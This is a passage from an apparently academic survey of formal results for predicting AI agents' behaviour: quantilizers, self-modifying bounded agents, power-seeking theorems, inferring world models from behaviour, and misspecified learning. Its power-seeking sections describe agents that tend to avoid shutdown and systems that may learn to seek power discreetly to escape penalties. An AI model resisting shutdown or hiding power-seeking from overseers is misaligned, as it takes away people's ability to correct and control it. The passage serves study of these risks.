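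The limit on harm follows in two steps. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which the utility function ignores and which is never negative. The quantilizer divides the probability of every action it keeps by q and gives the others probability zero. (An action on the boundary may get something in between.) Its probability Q(a) of choosing any action is therefore at most D(a)/q, and so

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a).

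The quantilizer's expected harm is thus at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If one in 10,000 of the trader's actions would cause a crash, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 100 chance. These bounds hold even if the utility function ranks every crash-causing action at the top, in which case a maximiser would certainly cause a crash. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

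Quantilizing also limits the optimiser's curse. When every option is worth 0, the option a 0.1-quantilizer picks has an estimated value of about 1.75 on average, however many options it ranks. The average estimate for a maximiser's pick keeps growing as the number of options increases.

To apply the bound, a forecaster needs to know D, q and how much harm D does, but not the agent's world model. The same reasoning applies when developers have a language model generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. An answer can be kept only if it is among the n, so its chance of being kept is at most n times its chance of appearing in a single draw. The expected harm is therefore at most n times that of a single answer.

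### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected harm. They also warn that lowering q can seem to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure.

MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes each decision separately, the factors multiply, so a harmful sequence of three actions can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely under a 0.1-quantilizer as under D. The agent can avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for doing so in simple multi-step problems. But *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents that observe a false reward in some states, finds that guarantees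 can be much weaker when an agent has to travel between the states where it receives reward.

The derivation also requires that c(a) is never negative, so the utility function may overrate actions but must not underrate them. Suppose some of the trader's actions have hidden harms and others have hidden benefits that balance them on average. A quantilizer could keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. Carey proves that quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the hidden benefits have an upper limit. If only the hidden harms have a limit, either pure imitation or pure optimisation gives a better guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

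Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In a pinball game, an agent could score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which was not the intended behaviour. The quantilizers learned from recordings of people playing. On all three tasks, they did better by the intended measure than agents trained to maximise the flawed score, which did badly. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation on only one task, which involved a hopping robot. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied. The experiments were small and the quantilizers only approximate, so the results are stronger evidence against maximising than for quantilizing.

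Another problem is that a quantilizer may not stay a quantilizer. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it has no special reason to preserve how it chooses actions when it improves itself or builds another agent.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Omohundro argued that capable systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that being able to self-modify does not harm a perfect utility maximiser. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examined what happens when the agent is slightly imperfect.

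In their model, the agent chooses both an action and the policy that will make its next choice at each step. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1. The agent discounts utility by a factor γ < 1 for each step of delay, so its discounted total can be at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. The agent can rewrite itself without using any resources or directly affecting the world, and nobody steps in to correct it.

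Tětek and colleagues define four kinds of imperfect agent:

- An *ε-optimizer* chooses slightly suboptimal actions. Its expected total utility is at most ε below the best attainable.
- An *ε-misaligned* agent has a utility function that is wrong by up to ε at each step.
- An *ε-ignorant* agent has a wrong world model. The probability it assigns to any event at the next step is wrong by up to ε.
- An *ε-impatient* agent uses a discount factor γ that is lower than the correct one, γ*.

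Each of the last three agents has one flaw and otherwise maximises perfectly. The table gives the most each agent can lose from step t onwards, valued as if step t were the present. The examples use an error of 0.01 and a maximum attainable utility of 100.

| Agent | Bound on the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ε-optimizer | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, 1 at step 459, 100 from step 918 |
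| ε-misaligned | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 2 |
| ε-ignorant | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 99.5 |
| ε-impatient | about (2γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*), where k = −1/log₂ γ | 42, for γ = 0.98 and γ* = 0.99 |

Only the ε-optimizer's bound grows with time, and it grows exponentially. A loss of δ at step t reduces the total, as valued at step 1, by only γ^(t−1) × δ, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε at step 1 may tolerate a loss of ε/γ^(t−1) at step t. In the example, it could adopt a series of policies that act perfectly for about 917 steps and then do nothing useful again, because this plan, as valued at step 1, is within 0.01 of the best possible. An ε-optimizer that could not rewrite itself would still make choices within 0.01 of the best at step 918, but this agent has replaced the policy that would have made them.

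Whether this loss matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers really care that little about step 918, they have lost almost nothing. But if they added the discount factor only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, the agent can fail completely at a time they care about.

The other three agents do not get worse with time, because a perfect maximiser has no reason to adopt a policy it considers inferior. Tětek and colleagues conclude that self-modification seems less dangerous for agents whose only flaw is limited knowledge. That is right, but the table also shows how much such agents can lose from the start. The impatient agent, for example, loses by taking utility early. The exponent k is the number of steps after which its discounting halves the value of utility. In the worst case, it takes everything available in the first k steps and gives up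 everything afterwards, whereas a correctly patient agent would do the reverse.

The ignorant agent can lose even more, because small errors about each step accumulate. In one of Tětek and colleagues' constructions, the agent earns utility only until the first bad signal. One action never causes a bad signal, and the other causes one 2 per cent of the time. The agent believes the probability is 1 per cent for both, so it is indifferent and may always take the worse one. If it does, it loses about two thirds of the attainable utility, although its probabilities are never wrong by more than one percentage point.

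Random errors can also cause large losses. In a similar environment, an agent whose probabilities are randomly one percentage point too high or too low loses at least 11 of the 100 on average. This is the optimiser's curse again, because the agent compares many possible futures and chooses one that its errors make look better than it is.

These results describe worst cases, except for those on random errors. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every slightly imperfect agent will deteriorate, and their ε-optimizer might lose nothing. The results do give forecasters a reason not to assume that a nearly optimal system will stay nearly optimal if it can rewrite itself.

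### Seeking power without being optimal

An agent's goal may be hard to discover, but some means are useful for almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence. Survival is one such means, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates with a phrase from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Acquiring resources and preventing others from changing one's goal are further examples. If the idea is correct, a forecaster could predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing its goal.

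Alexander Turner and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. The power of a state s is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s now and V*(s) is the total discounted reward that the best policy would collect from there. The average E runs over possible reward functions, and the first factor keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues proved that, in many environments, most reward functions favour actions that keep more options open. Being switched off leaves an agent with no options, so most reward functions also favour avoiding it.

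That proof applied to optimal policies, which no real agent is sure to have. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that optimality is unnecessary. Their example is the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three outcomes. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can get a cherry or an apple. Assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in every possible order, and compare an agent that maximises utility, one that minimises it, and a satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3:

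| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost | apple | ghost or cherry |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost | cherry | ghost or apple |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | apple | ghost or cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | cherry | ghost or apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | ghost | cherry or apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | ghost | cherry or apple |

The maximiser survives in four of the six cases. So does the minimiser, although it is as far from optimal as an agent can be. The satisficer is certain to survive in two cases and has an even chance in the other four. All three tend to survive because the agent is alive in two of the game's three possible endings.

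Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure *retargetable* if changing its settings, such as its utility function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose each setting under which the agent favours set A has n rearrangements under which it favours set B, and no rearrangement is counted twice. Then the agent favours B under at least n times as many settings as it favours A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2 for the maximiser, because we can swap the ghost's utility with that of either fruit.

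The theorem also applies to an agent that picks the best of k random options, to one that makes better options exponentially more likely, and to a quantilizer whose base distribution gives every option the same probability. It does not cover a quantilizer whose base distribution is one under which people rarely seize power, so Taylor's proposal could still work as intended.

Simon's original satisficer, which takes the first adequate option it finds, is also outside it. For such an agent, the search order can matter more than the number of options. If Pac-Man always considers the ghost first, he accepts it whenever it is worth 5 or 10 and dies in four cases out of six, but he always survives if he considers it last.

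The agent's world model matters too. If Pac-Man wrongly believed that the ghost was on the right and the fruit on the left, the same counting argument would show that he usually goes left and dies.

The tendency to seek power also depends on competence. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which an agent collects items from many rooms. DQN, an early deep learning system, explored too poorly to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards could send it elsewhere. A better explorer that prefers a key in the first room will leave the room to get a sword if we swap the two items' rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms are generally more retargetable. If so, a bounded optimiser can acquire the tendency long before it is close to an ideal maximiser.

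### From most goals to a particular system

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that these counts do not predict what any particular agent will do. An agent acts on the goals it has, so if it values being shut down more than anything else, it will shut itself down, however many rearrangements of its values would lead it to do otherwise. The counts would be informative if developers picked goals at random from all possible goals, but developers train systems to have particular ones.

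Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of the AI company DeepMind had already tried to fill this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They count only goals consistent with training, meaning those for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were consistent with training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end, a case of *goal misgeneralisation*.

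Suppose a trained agent in a new situation can shut down or carry on. Training has not determined how much the agent values states it never visited, so we can rearrange those values and still have a goal that fits the training. The agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once, but it could collect the reward for some other state repeatedly. If a goal favours shutdown, the shutdown reward must therefore be higher than that state's reward. If we swap the two rewards, the agent prefers to carry on. With n such states, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals then lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90 per cent if n is 9.

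This answers part of Thorstad's objection, but only under strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must learn a goal, and training must select that goal at random from all those compatible with the training rewards. Rewards can't be negative, the agent must give future rewards a lot of weight, and it must be unable to get from the new situation to any state it encountered in training. Random selection is the hardest assumption to accept, because a system that has learned to stop when asked in thousands of familiar situations probably won't assign an arbitrary value to stopping in a new one. To turn the 90 per cent into a forecast, we would need evidence about which of the compatible goals training tends to produce.

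The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, which would give designers an easy way to make agents harmless. If we reply that a sensible agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same, we can no longer infer much from the original model's single shutdown state. Rohin Shah's objection to coherence arguments raised a similar difficulty, because the prediction there also depended on which outcomes counted as the same.

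Even an agent that values power may not seek a dangerous amount of it. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Also, power in Turner's sense means only being in a good position to achieve one's goals, which an agent might want in order to save whales.

Training might not restrain a system in the same way. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that seeking power often produces useful results, which developers reward. If they penalise it only when they see it, they may end up rewarding systems that seek power discreetly.

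According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), results about instrumental convergence are more likely to predict the behaviour of future systems that could acquire absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could gain only a little more power has to weigh that gain against its other goals, so a forecaster would need to know what those goals are.

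## Proofs about predicting an agent from its observed behaviour

An observer may know an agent's goal and watch it indefinitely, yet still be unable to predict what it will do when its environment changes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much such an observer can predict. To make prediction easier, they assume that the agent always chooses the best action according to its own world model, and that this model is right about everything the observer has seen. In Simon's terms, the agent is subjectively rational, and only its world model is hidden from the observer.

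### Causal models and interventions

A causal model lists the variables in a situation and gives a rule that sets each variable's value from its causes, some of which may be hidden. An intervention replaces one of these rules with a fixed value. For example, if a hospital gives every patient a drug that keeps blood pressure high, the drug sets their blood pressure whatever it would otherwise have been. Observing high blood pressure is different, because patients who have it naturally may also be less fit. A treatment's results in those patients may therefore not show how it would work in everyone given the drug.

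Bellot and colleagues describe both the real world and the agent's world model as causal models. They claim only that the agent behaves as if it had such a model, not that it contains one. A *grounded agent* has correct beliefs about the effects of each of its possible decisions in the environment where the observer watched it. Trial-and-error training in that environment could produce such an agent. But a grounded agent may still be wrong about what would happen after an intervention.

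The *preference gap* between two decisions is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second, under the agent's world model for the new situation. Utility runs from 0 to 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1. If the gap is positive in every world model that fits the observations, the agent will not take the second decision. An agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two decisions, these conditions are the same.

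### Two world models that fit the same record

In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. The outcome is good (utility 1) or bad (utility 0). Hidden factors divide the patients into five equally common types. The observer cannot tell the types apart, but knows how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome follows each treatment. The hospital then plans to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that keeps their blood pressure high. The table shows whether each treatment works, first without the drug and then with it, under two possible world models.

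| Type | Blood pressure before | A before | B before | A, model 1 | B, model 1 | A, model 2 | B, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | normal | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | normal | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | high | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | normal | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Success rate | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

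The two models match on everything that has happened so far and differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure used to be normal. An AI with model 1 prefers B by 0.6, and an AI with model 2 prefers A by 0.4.

B seems better in the record. Among patients who already had high blood pressure, B worked for all and A for half. Among the others, each treatment worked for a third. A forecaster might reasonably expect the AI to choose B, but an AI with model 2 would choose A. Model 1 is the true one in the example, so A would work for only 20 per cent of patients, compared with 80 per cent for B. This is an *off-model situation*, although the AI had been right about the effects of both treatments until then.

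### When an observer can rule out a decision

Let p be the share of observed cases in which the new condition already held. In the medical example p is 0.4, the share of patients who had high blood pressure. Fixing a variable at the value it already had changes nothing, so the observer knows what a grounded agent expects in these cases. In the other cases, the agent's model could imply anything. The worst case for B is that B always fails there and A always succeeds, so

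gap of B over A ≥ p × (y_B − y_A) − (1 − p),

where y_B and y_A are the average utilities observed with each treatment when the condition held. The lower bounds in the medical example are therefore

B over A: 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) − 0.6 = −0.4
A over B: 0.4 × (0.5 − 1) − 0.6 = −0.8.

B's advantage in the AI's model could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. The observations have narrowed the range, which was −1 to 1 at the start, but the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

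Theorem 1 covers the general case, in which the agent sees some context c before it chooses and the intervention sets some variables to z. The observer can rule out a decision d* if, for some other decision d,

w_d × y_d > 1 − w_d* × (1 − y_d*), where w_d = P_d(c, z) / [1 − P_d(z) + P_d(c, z)].

P_d stands for the probabilities observed when the agent takes d, and y_d for the average utility of d when both c and z held. The same formula gives w_d*. The left side is the lowest expected utility that d could have in the agent's model, and the right side is the highest that d* could have. Without any context, both weights equal p, and the condition reduces to the simpler lower bound above being greater than zero. The condition is exact in the sense that if no alternative d satisfies it, at least one world model that fits the observations makes d* as good as any other choice.

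The result depends mainly on p, the share of observed cases in which the new condition held. In the simple case, the observer can rule out A only if p is greater than 1/(1 + g), where g is B's observed advantage when the condition held. In the medical example g is 0.5, so more than two thirds of the patients would need to have had high blood pressure. Since g cannot exceed 1, p must be more than one half whatever B's advantage. Watching the agent for longer in the same environment does not help, because p stays the same and the bounds already assume unlimited data.

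For a condition that never occurred during observation, p is 0 and the record does not constrain the preference gap. To predict the agent under that condition, an observer needs other information about its world model.

### Changing the assumptions

Bellot and colleagues recalculated the medical example under several other assumptions:

| Assumption | Lower bound, B over A | Lower bound, A over B |
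|---|---|---|
| Grounded AI, blood pressure fixed at high | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| AI's probabilities slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| AI pursues a proxy for the observed outcome | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| New population, 90% with high blood pressure | −0.55 | −1 |
| Unspecified change | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the AI's probability for any event can be wrong by up to 0.1. Bellot and colleagues found these two figures by sampling random sets of beliefs, which can miss the extremes. The exact minimums are slightly lower, at −0.6 and −0.9.

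The third row drops the assumption that the observer knows the AI's goal. The AI has its own idea of health, which agrees with the measured outcome at least 90 per cent of the time when the measured outcome is good. The lower bound for B over A is then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64. A bound of this form can never rise above zero, so this assumption about agreement would never be enough on its own for an observer to rule out a treatment. The observer would also need to know how often the AI sees a patient as healthy when the measured outcome is bad.

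In the fourth row, the AI moves from mostly young patients to an older population, and it knows how common high blood pressure is there but not why. The last row covers the case where the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed. Bellot and colleagues prove that no observer can then rule out any decision, whatever the earlier data were, because the AI might interpret the change in any way.

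Another relaxation makes the agent a simple *bounded optimiser*, which reliably rejects a decision only if another one is better by more than a threshold λ. The observer therefore has to show that the preference gap exceeds λ instead of zero. With λ = 0.1, more than 73 per cent of the observed patients would need to have high blood pressure, instead of more than 67 per cent. This relaxation covers an agent that cannot tell similar options apart, but not one that never considers the best option.

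Observing the agent in several environments can raise the lower bound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new situation fixes both blood pressure and diet, and that 40 per cent of ordinary patients already have high blood pressure and follow the diet. If B's advantage among them is 0.5, the lower bound is again −0.4. But suppose the observer has also seen the AI on a ward where everyone follows the diet and 80 per cent of patients have high blood pressure. If the AI is grounded there too and B's advantage is the same, the bound is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the observer can rule out A.

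Knowing part of the AI's causal model can help the observer even more. If the AI believes that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and the outcome, it expects patients on the drug to respond like those whose blood pressure was already high. Its preference gap for B over A is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the observer can predict that it will choose B without new observations.

These bounds cover every world model that fits the data, however strange. A forecaster who knew which models training tends to produce could make better predictions, but those predictions would no longer be certain. The bounds also do not take into account what the agent says about its plans. Bellot and colleagues point out that one could ask a language model what it would do, but its answer may not match its behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests a related approach, which infers a model's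 beliefs from its answers to probability questions and uses them to predict its decisions.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

The proofs so far assume that the agent has a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have one if it is good at a wide enough range of long tasks, and shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. For such agents, the proof rules out the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour does not need a world model because an agent can react to the world directly.

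The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, and a world model is an estimate of all these probabilities. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

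Two numbers describe the agent's competence. The goal depth n is the length of the longest sequence of sub-goals it can handle. The failure rate δ limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, this agent achieves it with probability at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The theorem does not assume that the agent's preferences are consistent or that it maximises expected utility.

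To recover a probability, a tester offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose the delivery robot's lift jams one time in ten, and the tester wants to find this figure from the robot's behaviour. The robot must take the lift 100 times, and it can succeed in either of two ways:

- turn left first, and then have at most k jams;
- turn right first, and then have more than k jams.

The first turn shows which bet the robot has taken. The tester repeats the question with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The chance of at most 9 jams is 45 per cent and of at most 10 is 58 per cent, so an ideal robot turns right for k up to 9 and left from k = 10. The tester can infer from this switch alone that the lift jams on between 9.6 and 10.6 per cent of trips. With only 10 trips, the robot would switch at k = 1, and the tester could infer only that the rate is between about 7 and 16 per cent.

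An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late. But even with δ = 0.5 it must switch at 9, 10 or 11 jams in 100 trips, because any other switching point would give it less than half the best possible chance of success on one of the bets.

If P is the true probability, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a true jam rate of 10 per cent, this gives the following limits in percentage points. A test with m trips needs a goal depth of 2m + 1, because each trip involves two sub-goals and the first turn adds one more.

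| Trips | Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 9.5 | 13.4 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 201 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 that can handle 1,000 trips reveals the jam rate as accurately as a perfect agent that can handle 100.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the lift jams once in 1,000 trips, the error limit for a perfect agent at depth 201 is 0.3 percentage points, which is three times the jam rate. A capable agent may therefore treat some rare events as impossible. This fits the robot whose map leaves out road closures, since an agent can do almost all of its tasks well without modelling them.

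This result does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed. If every action had the same chance of success, any choice would be optimal, whether that chance was 1 or 99 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer therefore cannot use the choices of an optimal short-sighted agent to narrow down any of the probabilities.

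### Testing the recovery method

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. The average errors for some of these combinations were:

| Goal depth in the test | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
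|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Testing with deeper goals helped most for the well-trained agents, and made little difference beyond a depth of 50. The agents with only 500 steps of experience probably had poor estimates themselves, which no test could improve. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition on δ. The method still worked well when an agent's average failure rate was low.

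However, the experiment does not test the most surprising part of the theorem, which is that a world model can be recovered even from an agent built without one. The recovery method used only the agents' choices, but these agents had been designed to learn an explicit model and plan with it.

The theorem also recovers the true probabilities, which limits its use for predicting mistakes. A robot whose world model puts the jam rate at 5 per cent when it is 20 per cent switches bets at 5 jams instead of 20. At k = 10 it bets that there will be at most 10 jams and almost always loses, so its failure rate is not low and the theorem as stated does not apply to it. Richens and colleagues show that the same method works if the agent is competent by the standards of its own world model. The method then recovers the model the agent acts on, including its errors, so the tester gets the 5 per cent figure.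 Simon's kind of prediction requires this information. However, the result assumes that the agent acts consistently on a single model, which a tester cannot take for granted.

The theorem proves only that an agent's choices contain the information in its world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Interpretability researchers instead look for world models in a network's internal activity, where they can find knowledge that an agent has but uses badly.

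### Many goals and many environments

One of these papers proves that an agent's behaviour does not determine its world model, and the other proves that the model can be inferred from behaviour. The results are compatible because the observers see different behaviour. The medical AI has one goal, so each choice shows only which treatment it considers better. The robot's tester can set any goal, and varies k until the robot's choice changes. The value of k at which this happens measures a probability. An observer who cannot choose the agent's goals may wait a long time for goals that reveal its world model.

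The two papers also concern different parts of the model. The recovery method reveals the probabilities in the environment where the agent is competent. In the medical example, the observer already knows these probabilities, but the two world models still differ. Testing the AI on many more goals in the same hospital would distinguish them only if the AI could prescribe the blood-pressure drug itself, because the method would then also recover the probabilities of the drug's effects.

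Richens and Everitt proved a related result in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). As Richens and colleagues summarise it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to problems with a series of decisions.

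Adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. Suppose two features of a state always change together, such as a warning light and a fault in a machine. An agent can plan perfectly well if it knows how often each combination follows each action, even if it doesn't know whether the fault turns on the light or the reverse. It needs to know which causes which once somebody covers or disconnects the light. To predict behaviour after changes like these, a tester has to vary the agent's environment as well as its goals.

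### Extensions and objections

The recovery theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation and can see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. If the agent randomises, recovery requires a failure rate below one half. In the lift example, a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two bets wins half the time, which is at least half of the best possible chance, although it knows nothing about the lift. Randomising also makes recovery less precise. With 100 trips, a jam rate of 10 per cent and δ = 0.25, the error bound is about 6 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for an agent that does not randomise. The method can fail completely when the agent sees only part of the state, because if all states look alike to the agent,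 its behaviour gives no information about how they change.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) relaxes the condition on competence, requiring only a low average failure rate over the test goals. This is closer to what Richens and colleagues found in their experiment. The result still does not cover one-step goals or, without further assumptions, knowledge of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

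A more serious objection is that no real agent is uniformly competent. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent chooses by a fixed rule based on the current state and is not optimal, no limit below 100 per cent on its failure rate holds for goals of every depth. For example, if an agent's success rate on one kind of step is 99 per cent of the best possible, its success rate on a goal that requires 69 such steps in a row is about half the best possible, and the ratio falls further for longer goals.

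This weakens the claim in the paper's title more than the theorem itself. The proof by Richens and colleagues uses only a small set of goals for each probability, so it applies wherever an agent is good at those goals. But a tester should not infer from an agent's general competence that its whole world model is accurate. Lu and colleagues give the example of web tasks, where success often depends on a single step such as logging in. An agent can do well on such tasks even if its model of the parts it does not rely on is completely wrong.

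Lu and colleagues therefore propose to certify a world model one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. The error for a certified transition shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the 1/√n in the general bound of Richens and colleagues. However, Lu and colleagues' procedure checks the agent's choices against the transition's true probability, which the tester must already know, so it can't be used to learn what the agent believes about transitions whose probabilities nobody has measured.

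Lu and colleagues report that, outside the certified transitions, any consistent model built from the agent's behaviour must differ from the real environment. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) has a similar limit. It defines models of an agent and its environment from their actual interaction, so the definitions cover only the courses of events that the two can produce together, and anything else has to be filled in by convention. For a forecaster, this is the same difficulty as the missing blood-pressure data, because a new situation may make the agent rely on a part of its model that its past successes never depended on.

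## Agents that learn with a model that cannot fit the world

The medical AI in the previous section went wrong only when its surroundings changed. An agent with a *misspecified model*, like the delivery robot whose map had no entry for the road closure, can stay wrong no matter how much experience it gets. Economists have worked out what such an agent ends up believing and doing. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory have recently applied these results to deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in language models.

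### The least wrong belief

Suppose an agent keeps tossing a fair coin, but its model allows only four values for the chance of heads: 25, 30, 60 or 90 per cent. After each toss it shifts weight towards the values that made the result more likely. The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that such an agent ends up believing the value with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth. For a coin whose true chance of heads is p, the divergence of a believed chance θ is

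KL(p, θ) = p ln(p/θ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − θ)).

This measures how fast evidence builds up against θ. For the fair coin, it is 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511 for the four values. It is lowest for 60 per cent, so the agent becomes certain that heads comes up 60 per cent of the time. If the agent starts by giving the four values equal weight, after 100 tosses it will typically favour 60 per cent over 30 per cent by about 800 to 1. Further tosses increase its confidence without making it more accurate.

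Esponda and Pouzo use this example in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), along with a variant in which the model allows only 25 and 75 per cent. These two values are equally wrong, so the agent swings forever between near certainty in one and near certainty in the other.

### When actions produce the data

A coin lands the same way whatever the agent believes. Most agents, however, choose what to do, and their actions affect what they observe. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended Berk's result to this case. Their agent goes round a loop:

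1. Its actions generate data from the real world.
2. It adopts the belief that fits those data best, out of those its model allows.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected utility under that belief, which generates more data.

Let σ(a) be the share of the time that the agent takes action a, Q(a) the true distribution of the results, and Q_θ(a) the distribution according to its model with parameter θ. The best-fitting parameters are

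Θ*(σ) = argmin Σ σ(a) × KL(Q(a), Q_θ(a)), over all θ that the model allows.

A *Berk–Nash equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour σ that sustains itself because some belief confined to Θ*(σ) makes every action in the pattern optimal. If an agent's actions settle down, they settle on such an equilibrium.

One of the examples in Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 chapter concerns overconfidence. To illustrate it with numbers, suppose that a worker's average output is (ability + effort) × r, where r is the return to effort, and that effort costs effort²/2. The true ability and return are both 1, so the best effort is 1. The worker starts with the correct value of r but is certain that their ability is 2, and learns only about r. At an effort of 1 they produce 2 units on average where they expected 3, and conclude that r is 0.67. They cut their effort to 0.67, again produce less than they expected, and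 lower their estimate further. The process ends with both effort and estimated return at 0.62. At that point the worker's model predicts average output correctly, so they have no reason to revise it, even though experience has moved their estimate of r away from the true value.

In another example, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price brings in 68 on average and the high price 20. The monopolist assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises. A straight line can fit average sales at two prices, but the monopolist's model does not allow one steep enough.

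| Price charged so far | Expected revenue at 2 | Expected revenue at 10 | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 2 | 68 | 100 | 10 |
| always 10 | 54 to 60 | 20 | 2 |

Whichever of the two prices the agent has been charging, the other looks better, so it never settles on one. In the only equilibrium, it charges the high price one time in 36, and its revenue averages 66.7, just 2 per cent below the best possible.

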